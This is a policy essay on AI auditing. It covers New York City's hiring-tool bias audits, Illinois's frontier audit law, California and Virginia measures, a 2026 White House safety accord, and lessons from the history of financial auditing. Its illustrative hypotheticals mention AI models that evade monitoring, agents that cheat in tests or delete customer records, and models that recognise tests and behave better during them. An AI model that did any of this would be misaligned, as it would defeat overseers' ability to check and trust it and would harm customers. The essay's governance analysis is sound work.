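In all the previous cases, readers could at least find out what question the auditor was trying to answer. But the White House has not published its August 2026 framework for testing AI models, so the public does not know its criteria.

Keeping the test framework secret breaks ICAEW's rule that users must have access to the criteria. If a developer announced that its model had passed, a hospital would not know whether the test had anything to do with medicine. A bank worried about fraud would not know whether the permitted failure rate was 5% or 0.1%. They would learn little from the result even if the evidence were excellent and the testers completely independent.

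A government can have good reasons for secrecy. Like other evaluators, it has reason to hide its test questions, and a list of the cyberattacks that most worry officials might help a foreign intelligence service. But these reasons apply mainly to the questions and some technical details. The government could still publish the categories of risk, the kind of evidence it accepts, who does the testing, what happens when a model fails, and perhaps some of the thresholds.

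A secret framework can help the officials who use it, and perhaps a company that learns privately that its model is unsafe, but it does little about the shortage NTIA described. Outside auditors cannot apply criteria they have not seen, researchers cannot point out mistakes in them, and a standards committee cannot turn them into a consensus standard. If each company learned only its own result, even the developers might not know whether the government had judged them all by the same rules.

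## Laws and pledges that require audits before standards exist

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because standards were late. Some American lawmakers have instead required audits before anyone had settled how to judge the results. New York City did this in a 2021 law on hiring software, and researchers have had time to study the resulting audits.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

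Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers score or screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

Under New York City's AI hiring law, the employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

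The city did give auditors a formula. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio". This is the same ratio of selection rates that has to reach 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

But the law has no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that fact, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The idea was that applicants would use the results to decide where to apply, which would push employers and software vendors towards fairer tools.

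### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers for compliance five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge its decision. When an employer has published nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, falls outside its scope or has no such tool. The study coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

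Employers also had a financial reason not to disclose unfavorable audits. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more, so some employers might prefer to risk the fine. This incentive is close to the one BSA warned NTIA about, but the study could not show how many employers acted on it.

### What the audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

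Some of the audits could not have detected bias. City rules let auditors use "test data" when they don't have enough real data, but define it only as data that is not historical. About 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so the impact ratios would tend to be close to 1 no matter how biased the tool was.

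Audits that used real data had problems too. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise the use of the median, because employers set their own cut-offs. In a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 500 of each might score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 30/70, or about 0.43.

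An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison group.

Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

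When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants belonged to one group, an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for an applicant choosing an employer.

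As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is a warning sign. The earlier study found that about 96% of ratios were above 0.8. These figures are compatible because each report contains many ratios, about 30 on average in the earlier study. A campaigner and a vendor could therefore use accurate figures to give opposite impressions of the audits.

Without official guidance on what counts as a good result, some auditors and vendors decided for themselves. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. NTIA's commenters had predicted this kind of audit-washing.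 These cases confirm that it happens, but they do not show how often.

### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

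The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. One company can have several problems, so the count does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. The review also did not cover employers that published no audit.

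The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complained, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. *Null Compliance* had described the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

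### Which failures came from missing standards

New York's experience is sometimes cited as proof that audits fail without standards, but the failures had several causes.

| What went wrong | Main cause | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 373 of 391 employers posted no audit | Scope, since employers decide whether the law covers them | A clearer definition and a public register of tools |
| Some auditors used random test data | No standard for evidence | Rules on what test data must represent |
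| 54% of audits had a ratio above 1 | An ambiguous standard | A precise rule for choosing the comparison group |
| Auditors and vendors announced their own verdicts | No criteria for a pass | A pass mark, or rules for stating conclusions |
| 86% of audits lacked the date the employer first used the tool | Enforcement, since the law already required it | Routine checks |
| Researchers found no 2024 audit to follow 12 of the 25 reports from 2023 | Possibly enforcement, though some employers may have stopped using the tools | A central archive |
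| Most test complaints never reached the department | Enforcement | A working complaints process |

Better standards would have made the published audits more trustworthy, but they would not have led the other employers to publish any. The law also places duties on employers, while the vendors hold much of the data and know how the software works, so even an auditor with an excellent method could have lacked the evidence to apply it.

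Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws, several of which could be adopted without better measurement methods. For example, they want employers to submit audits to a central public archive in a standard format and to keep old audits online. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Other recommendations, such as guidelines for turning results into an overall verdict, would be harder to carry out because policymakers would have to agree on what is acceptable.

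The law helped create an auditing industry, as NTIA later hoped mandatory audits would. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors in their sample, and auditing firms have started to propose better requirements. But when clients choose their auditors and the law sets no pass mark, the market does not necessarily reward the most careful firm.

### Illinois audits developers against their own promises

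The state laws of 2026 cover much more powerful systems. On 6 July, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 these developers must hire an auditor every year. A summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, describes the auditor as a qualified third party with no financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

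The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own frontier AI framework, the document that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois requires this framework to cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The developer must address all of these subjects, but it decides what to promise on each one.

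This kind of audit can still be useful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two earlier laws on frontier AI safety and transparency. Those laws rely mainly on developers' own disclosures, and Illinois adds an auditor to check them. A developer will probably use much the same framework in all three states, so an audit for Illinois could also show Californians and New Yorkers whether the company follows that framework.

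The main danger is that developers will promise less. A company might commit in its framework to delay a release if a model evades monitoring in more than 1% of tests. Once an auditor starts checking, the company's lawyers may want to replace the 1% limit with a promise to "consider the results". If the model then evaded monitoring in 10% of tests, managers could release it anyway, and the auditor could still confirm that they had considered the results. Because the framework is public, outsiders could at least notice the change and ask about it.

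Illinois can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that makes just over $500 million a year, and they are trivial for the largest companies. Companies would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing a big customer, so the published part of the audit is important.

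### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California has started with rules for auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Barcott, Transparency Coalition, October 2026) describes two complementary laws enacted that year. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its staff testified at hearings on both.

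As the Coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to buy an audit. California may therefore avoid New York City's problem of compulsory audits done with poor methods, but its auditors may have few customers at first. Illinois could create some demand in 2028, since several of the largest frontier developers are based in California and will need an auditor by then.

Buyers can use a registry to see which auditors are in the market, but whether it helps them identify good ones depends on the requirements for joining. The ban on unregistered audits also makes the loose meaning of "audit" a legal problem. If California defines the word broadly, a university team might have to register before publishing criticism, but a narrow definition could let a weak auditor avoid the registry by calling its work an "evaluation".

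Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent verification organizations and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The current law does not require audits or set criteria for them.

Federal measures are still only proposals. The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced in 2024, would have NIST develop voluntary guidelines for third-party evaluators. It would supply some of the missing standards without requiring audits. Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, is still a draft.

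### The White House accord

The federal government has obtained a voluntary commitment instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

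1. The company runs controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should ensure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

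The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a public report. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the White House published dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee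 meeting. The auditor has no deadline to finish.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the standards

The companies have therefore agreed to hire auditors up to a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably use. An accountant following ISAE 3000 needs suitable criteria before agreeing to give an assurance opinion. In December, such an accountant could agree to review a company's plans or test the company against another standard, but could hardly commit to an opinion based on unwritten standards.

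An auditor who signs a contract before the standards are written cannot know how much work the job will take. If the standards later require testing every internal model, a fee based on one model will be far too low, and the auditor will be tempted to test less. The developer can also write its standards after choosing the auditor and learning what that auditor is likely to look for.

An auditor hired early can point out requirements in the draft standards that nobody could check. If the draft requires staff to review serious alerts "promptly", for example, the company can change this to "within 24 hours". But if the auditor recommends the 24 hours, they will later have to judge a standard they helped write. A company could use one firm for advice and another for the audit, though there may not be enough qualified firms for all six companies to do so.

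The auditor also needs time to find out whether the controls work. On 1 February, an auditor may be able to judge whether a new alert system is well designed, but not whether staff consistently respond to its alerts. In the SOC 2 examinations that accountants carry out, a Type 1 report covers the design of controls at a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often three months to a year. An auditor who started observing a new control in February could not produce even a three-month report until May. Older controls, such as the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, already have a record that an auditor could examine.

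The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company may write its own standards. If so, a favourable audit could mean something different at each of the six companies. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, so their rules may converge. That would make the audits easier to compare, though an agreement among six companies would not be a consensus standard.

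### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain if the companies had to use accredited auditors.

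Her criticism is still reasonable. As reported, the accord would apparently let a company hire a firm that helped design its controls, or one that gets most of its income from the company. Desai proposes that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and undergo independent quality review. Most of these measures would be useful whether or not the assessor was accredited.

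The accord also doesn't specify what kind of expertise the auditor needs. Because it allows an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic might be able to nominate METR, and OpenAI might nominate one of its four embedded assessors. These organisations know a lot about how models misbehave, but accounting and security firms have more experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures every day. Desai thinks assessments need both kinds of expertise, and points to a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1's technical tests of agents.

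### Three ways to fill the gap

The measures leave different parts of the audit unsettled, as the table shows.

| Measure | Who must be audited | Against what | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers' hiring and promotion tools that the law covers | A formula with no pass mark | Normally the employer | A summary on the employer's website |
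| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's own framework | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted in 2026) | Nobody, under these two laws | Standards that working groups will develop | Left to the market | The registry lists auditors, not results |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted in 2026) | Nobody | Nothing yet | Undecided | No audits to publish |
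| White House accord (auditors hired by 31 December 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | The company's own controls and standards | The company | No public report among the four layers |

Governments could write the criteria themselves. New York City's formula has faults, but because the law required every auditor to report the same kinds of ratio, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by 11 firms into one dataset. The city could also have adopted the four-fifths rule, which American employers have used for decades, as a pass mark for hiring. Frontier AI has no comparable rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks and that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design. A legislature that wrote a detailed test for frontier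 models today might have to rewrite it within a year.

The federal government has judged AI models without publishing its criteria. Forlini (2026) reports in *Fortune* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company to improve their security before making them available. This was faster than writing a public standard, but an independent auditor could not use an unpublished framework to judge the next model.

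A second option is for governments to license private bodies to write the detailed criteria. These bodies can hire specialists and revise their tests more often than a legislature can. But if developers can choose among them, the most lenient body may get the most business. Governments could prevent this by setting the risk limit themselves and leaving the test methods to the bodies, or by withdrawing the licences of lenient ones.

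Either way, someone in government would have to understand the audits well enough to recognise a bad one. New York City's department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17, even though the department was checking fairly simple ratios. A state agency would find it much harder to judge whether an IVO had tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous ability from a model. Licensing might mean a government has less technical detail to write, but it would still need almost as much expertise.

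The third option, auditing a company against its own policy, is the only one that developers and auditors can use immediately. It suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether a company ran every test it promised before a release. Auditors can answer these without a consensus on how much risk is acceptable, which may be why both Illinois and the White House have chosen this option. The drawback, as with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, is that a company with ambitious promises can fail while one with vague promises passes.

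Illinois handles this better than the accord because it specifies the subjects a framework must cover and requires the developer to publish both the framework and a version of the audit. A reader could then discover that a company had kept a weak promise, whereas under the accord a reader might learn only that the company had hired an auditor.

Governments can also combine these options over time. California's working groups might finish some common criteria before Illinois's first compulsory audits in 2028. An auditor could then report separately on whether a developer had kept its own promises and whether those promises met the Californian criteria, so customers would know if a developer had kept its promises but promised too little.

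## Other barriers to independent assurance, and whether standards should come first

Even if California's working groups write excellent criteria before 2028, the auditors who apply them may still depend on developers for income, struggle to hire qualified staff, and have few clients except those who come because of the law. They may not know what their liability would be if they wrongly approved a dangerous model. NTIA called the lack of standards a barrier to assurance but did not measure how it compares with these other barriers.

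### What held British companies back

*Industry temperature check* (2022), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, is a small study of barriers to AI assurance. It draws on 41 responses to an online survey, two ministerial roundtables, a symposium and a series of interviews. The survey covered recruitment, finance, and connected and automated vehicles, and respondents picked the three most pressing barriers in their sector.

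A lack of knowledge or skills was the only barrier that ranked as a high priority in all three sectors. Weak demand ranked high in recruitment and vehicles, and medium in finance. A lack of relevant standards ranked high in finance and vehicles, but recruitment respondents did not identify it as a barrier.

The vehicle respondents' answer is odd because one public database already listed more than 175 standards for connected and automated driving. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that many organisations did not know about them. Some may have known about them and found them unsuitable, but the apparent shortage was probably at least partly a lack of awareness, which writing more standards would not fix.

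The survey is weak evidence. It covered 41 people across three sectors, an average of fewer than 14 per sector, and the Centre thought the list of barriers for recruitment might be short because the sample there was smaller. The research also began in spring 2022, before most businesses had tried a chatbot. The survey was aimed at sectors that use AI, whereas NTIA's claim is mainly about the people who audit it.

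Three years later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with about 12,500 employees. The government thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require annual growth of about 30%. The roadmap put the number of firms at more than 524 in one place and 161 in another, without explaining the difference. It described third-party firms as a "relatively small portion" of the market but gave no figure, so readers can infer little from the £1.01 billion about how much independent auditing Britain has.

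The government listed four barriers for third-party firms: quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. Missing standards come under quality, because without them nobody can be sure what criteria AI systems or their assessors should meet. Buyers also had trouble judging the certificates that assessors held, none of which came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. In 2022 companies had asked for a credible way to recognise good assessors, and they still lacked one in 2025.

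### Auditors whom the client chooses and pays

A developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of how to turn AI assurance into a profession, defines a third-party assessor as one that has no contract with the company it assesses, which would exclude an auditor hired by the developer. Under that definition, the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 would be second-party, and METR's unpaid staff at Anthropic might be too, since they work there on agreed terms.

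Standards can prohibit particular conflicts of interest, but only those their drafters anticipate. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, does not cover an evaluator's recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Better drafting could fix these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back, and this problem is harder to fix.

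The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Developers would pay fees into a common system, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An auditor that gave a developer a failing result would not lose its next job as a result.

The fee would be optional, however, so a developer that expected to fail could stay out unless customers or a law penalized it for doing so. Auditors could still hope for jobs at the companies they were auditing. The Federation of American Scientists also expects more partisan influence on federal agencies, which is a concern for a plan that relies on a federal clearinghouse.

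Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund that companies pay into jointly. Assessments currently rely on unpredictable philanthropy. With a joint fund, no single client could punish an auditor by withholding a fee, though the companies together could still let the fund run out of money.

A standard would therefore ease this problem by banning some relationships and requiring disclosure of others. Removing the problem would require someone other than the developer to choose the auditor and control access.

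### Too few qualified people

British assurance firms told the government that they struggled to find staff who understand machine learning, law, governance and standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors also need to judge an AI system's effects on society. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because relevant courses are expensive and few are of practical use.

Groves and colleagues, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, fluency in law and risk management experience. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply these skills in practice, and who should certify professionals as having them. Some also doubted that certification would make practices consistent enough to be more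 effective. The sample is too small to show how widespread these disagreements are.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks because auditing lending software requires different knowledge from auditing social media. They also want the profession to develop strong ethical norms alongside its formal rules. A certified auditor can still give in to pressure from a client, and the disapproval of colleagues may deter this better than more exams would.

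The UK government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use (such as a bias audit), and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals. A consortium would spend its first year on foundations for a profession, including a voluntary code of ethics. It would also help develop a skills framework and map the information assessors need from clients. It would then work towards certifying or registering professionals, perhaps beginning with auditors. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which defines competence for different specialisms in that field.

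The government put off the other two options, accrediting firms and certifying processes, largely because of missing standards. Accreditation would have limited effect while accredited firms had few standards to certify against, and certifying a process might imply a consensus on good practice that did not exist. But people can learn to question evidence, recognise a conflict of interest and document their work before anyone settles how to test a model. The roadmap is evidence that useful work can start without standards, even though their absence holds some things back.

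A standard for skills would help universities and employers decide what to teach, but it would not quickly produce experienced auditors or stop AI companies from hiring them away.

### Customers who do not ask for audits

Participants in the 2022 research strongly believed that assurance gives a company a competitive edge, but they complained of weak demand. One explanation is that buyers assume somebody else has done the checking. Recruitment firms often buy their AI tools, and many did not know they might have to monitor them.

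Other buyers would like an audit but cannot insist on one. The European think tank interface contrasts them with car manufacturers, which are usually powerful enough to demand extensive certification from suppliers. A start-up that builds on a large company's AI model generally has to accept the terms it is offered. Suppose 1,000 small companies use the same model and an audit costs $300,000, the low end of the estimate by Brundage and colleagues for their lightest frontier audit. If the developer bought one audit and shared it with all of them, the cost would be $300 per customer. No customer will pay $300,000 alone, and few could persuade the developer to give their auditor access.

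A standard would help a large buyer, such as a hospital group, because the buyer could name the standard in a contract instead of devising its own test. It would do little for the start-up, which has no power to negotiate. Participants in the UK research and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed identified regulation as a major driver of assurance.

Insurers could create demand too. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarises an event at which Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, gave three reasons for a company to seek verification: clearer liability, eligibility for insurance and a market advantage. All three would depend on courts, insurers or customers trusting the verification.

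### Who pays for a wrong opinion

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue an accountant who certified misleading figures in a share offering. The accountant has a defence if they investigated reasonably. An AI auditor who wrongly approves a model would face general contract and negligence law, which courts have hardly applied to this kind of work.

Resolving the uncertainty about auditors' liability creates a problem either way. If an auditor charges $300,000 and there is a 2% chance that a wrong opinion leads to a $50 million claim, the expected cost of claims is $1 million, more than three times the fee. An auditor with full liability would have to charge far more, buy insurance or refuse the job. If the contract caps liability at the fee, the auditor has less reason to be careful. Someone harmed by the model may also have no contract with the auditor.

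Standards would help courts decide whether an auditor was negligent, for much the same reason that yes-or-no audits are easier to defend. But legislators or courts would still have to decide who can sue, for how much, and whether a contract can limit the claim.

NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* also discusses safe harbours, rules that protect someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. A safe harbour for independent researchers could let them test a model without fear that its developer will sue them. This would increase outside scrutiny and hardly need a technical standard. A safe harbour for AI companies is more controversial, because its value to the public depends on what a company must do to qualify.

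### The case against early standards

Committees often write standards around what their members already do. If most AI agents cheat in 4% of runs, for example, a committee might set the limit at 5%, and almost every product would pass. A developer that later cut its rate to 0.5% would get the same certificate as a competitor at 4%, so it would have less reason to improve. Some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues felt that standards often limit both the process of assurance and its results.

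An early standard could also protect companies in court. Under Fathom's proposal, a verified company would gain a "rebuttable presumption" that it had met a heightened standard of care. Suppose a company's agent passes its tests for cheating and then deletes a customer's records, a failure the tests did not cover. If the presumption applied to the whole product, the customer would have to prove that the company was careless, and much of the evidence would be in the company's logs. A legislature could reduce this danger by limiting the presumption to the harms the verifier examined and ending it when the model changes materially.

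Fathom proposes that the government set the goals for safety or acceptable risk, using public feedback, and leave the technical criteria to licensed verifiers. Verified companies would want to keep their legal protection, which would add to the pressure on verifiers to be lenient.

Large companies can afford to meet standards more easily than small ones can. A $300,000 audit costs 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15% for one that earns $2 million. The Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. According to research cited by the UK government, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Schellman's Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps across the market.

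Large companies may also write the rules. In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that the talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body would have the frontier expertise that ISO lacks, but smaller competitors might have to pass tests designed around the largest companies' products.

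The science is also immature. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. If a standards committee had made those metrics compulsory, auditors would have had to keep using them until the standard was revised.

Some people therefore prefer voluntary frameworks to audits for now. A company can adapt a framework to its own products, change its methods when better ones appear, and record doubts without failing an audit. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance alongside longer-term standards, partly so that companies can apply their risk management frameworks more flexibly. In the UK research, some participants from finance thought their existing assurance methods might be adequate for AI. They were hesitant about new standards and preferred clear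 guidance on adapting those methods.

That makes sense for a bank, because a regulator already examines how it manages risk. It is less convincing for a developer that nobody supervises, since outsiders cannot tell whether it follows the framework. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the US National Security Agency's chief AI officer, calls voluntary commitments a start but argues that genuine safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

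### Why weak audits can drive out strong ones

Having no standards is also risky. Suppose a careful auditor charges $1 million and a careless one charges $100,000, and both report that they "found no serious problems". Customers who cannot tell the reports apart will not pay extra for a product with the better audit. Developers then have little reason to spend the extra $900,000, and the careful auditor has to cut corners or leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

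The UK research found early signs of such a market. Assurance providers might each use different metrics, and organisations found it hard to decide which provider or technique suited them. Similarly, Stanford HAI's workshop account, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, notes that there is no clear framework for telling which AI evaluators to trust and on what subjects.

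Most of the objections to early standards concern pass marks and prescribed tests. They apply much less to a rule requiring auditors to disclose how long they worked, what they had access to, which tests they ran, and who paid them. Such a rule would not fix test methods too early or set a low bar for models, and it would take little effort to follow. NTIA distinguished criteria for audits from criteria for auditors, and expected independent audits to need both. Standards for auditors' conduct and disclosures could come early, while pass marks wait until researchers know what a test result means. Early pass marks could be reasonable for narrow, well-understood tasks if they have an expiry date.

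Disclosure has limits. A hospital may not know whether 40 hours of testing is a lot, and auditors may fill their reports with standard phrases. But disclosure would still let specialists, journalists and insurers compare audits, and they could warn everyone else.

*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote California's law on verification standards, has called on countries and AI companies to set up standards committees, partly so that evaluators can do their jobs properly.

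### How financial auditing developed

The US Congress made financial audits compulsory for many companies in the 1930s, before auditing standards were complete. Much of the detail was added later, some of it after scandals.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1917 | The Federal Reserve Board publishes voluntary guidance on auditing, prepared by the accounting profession |
| 1933 | The Securities Act requires companies that offer new securities to the public to provide independently audited accounts, with some exemptions |
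| 1934 | The Securities Exchange Act creates the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can require audited annual reports from listed companies |
| 1938 | Investigators discover that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, has invented about $19 million of assets |
| 1939 | The American Institute of Accountants makes it normal procedure to observe stock counts and to confirm debts with the customers who owe them |
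| 1941 | The SEC requires auditors to state whether they followed generally accepted auditing standards |
| 1948 | The Institute's members approve a written set of general auditing standards |
| 2002 | After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress creates a board to set auditing standards for public companies and inspect their auditors |

For several years, auditors therefore had to declare that they followed "generally accepted" standards that their profession had not yet formally adopted. Compulsory audits gave accountants work and experience. They also led to a public failure that accountants could learn from, when McKesson & Robbins claimed to own goods in empty warehouses and its auditors relied on paperwork. After 1939, auditors normally had to check such goods in person.

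On this evidence, a country can require audits before it has finished the standards, and may get better standards as a result. But AI auditors in 2026 are worse placed than accountants were in 1933. Accountants already had professional bodies, licensing exams and published guidance, and they checked books kept by a method merchants had used for centuries. Many large companies already bought audits voluntarily. AI auditing has little of this, which is why the UK wants to build a profession first.

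The remedy for McKesson & Robbins was also available at once, because auditors already knew how to count inventory. Nobody yet has a comparable remedy for a model that, unlike inventory, can recognise a test and behave better during it.

Learning from failed audits also means accepting the harm they cause. Investors lost money at McKesson & Robbins, but the company survived and the auditing profession corrected its procedures within a year. If the first big failure of an AI audit involves a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm may be too great to justify learning this way. Trial and error is more defensible for an ordinary hiring tool, although the errors still harm rejected applicants.

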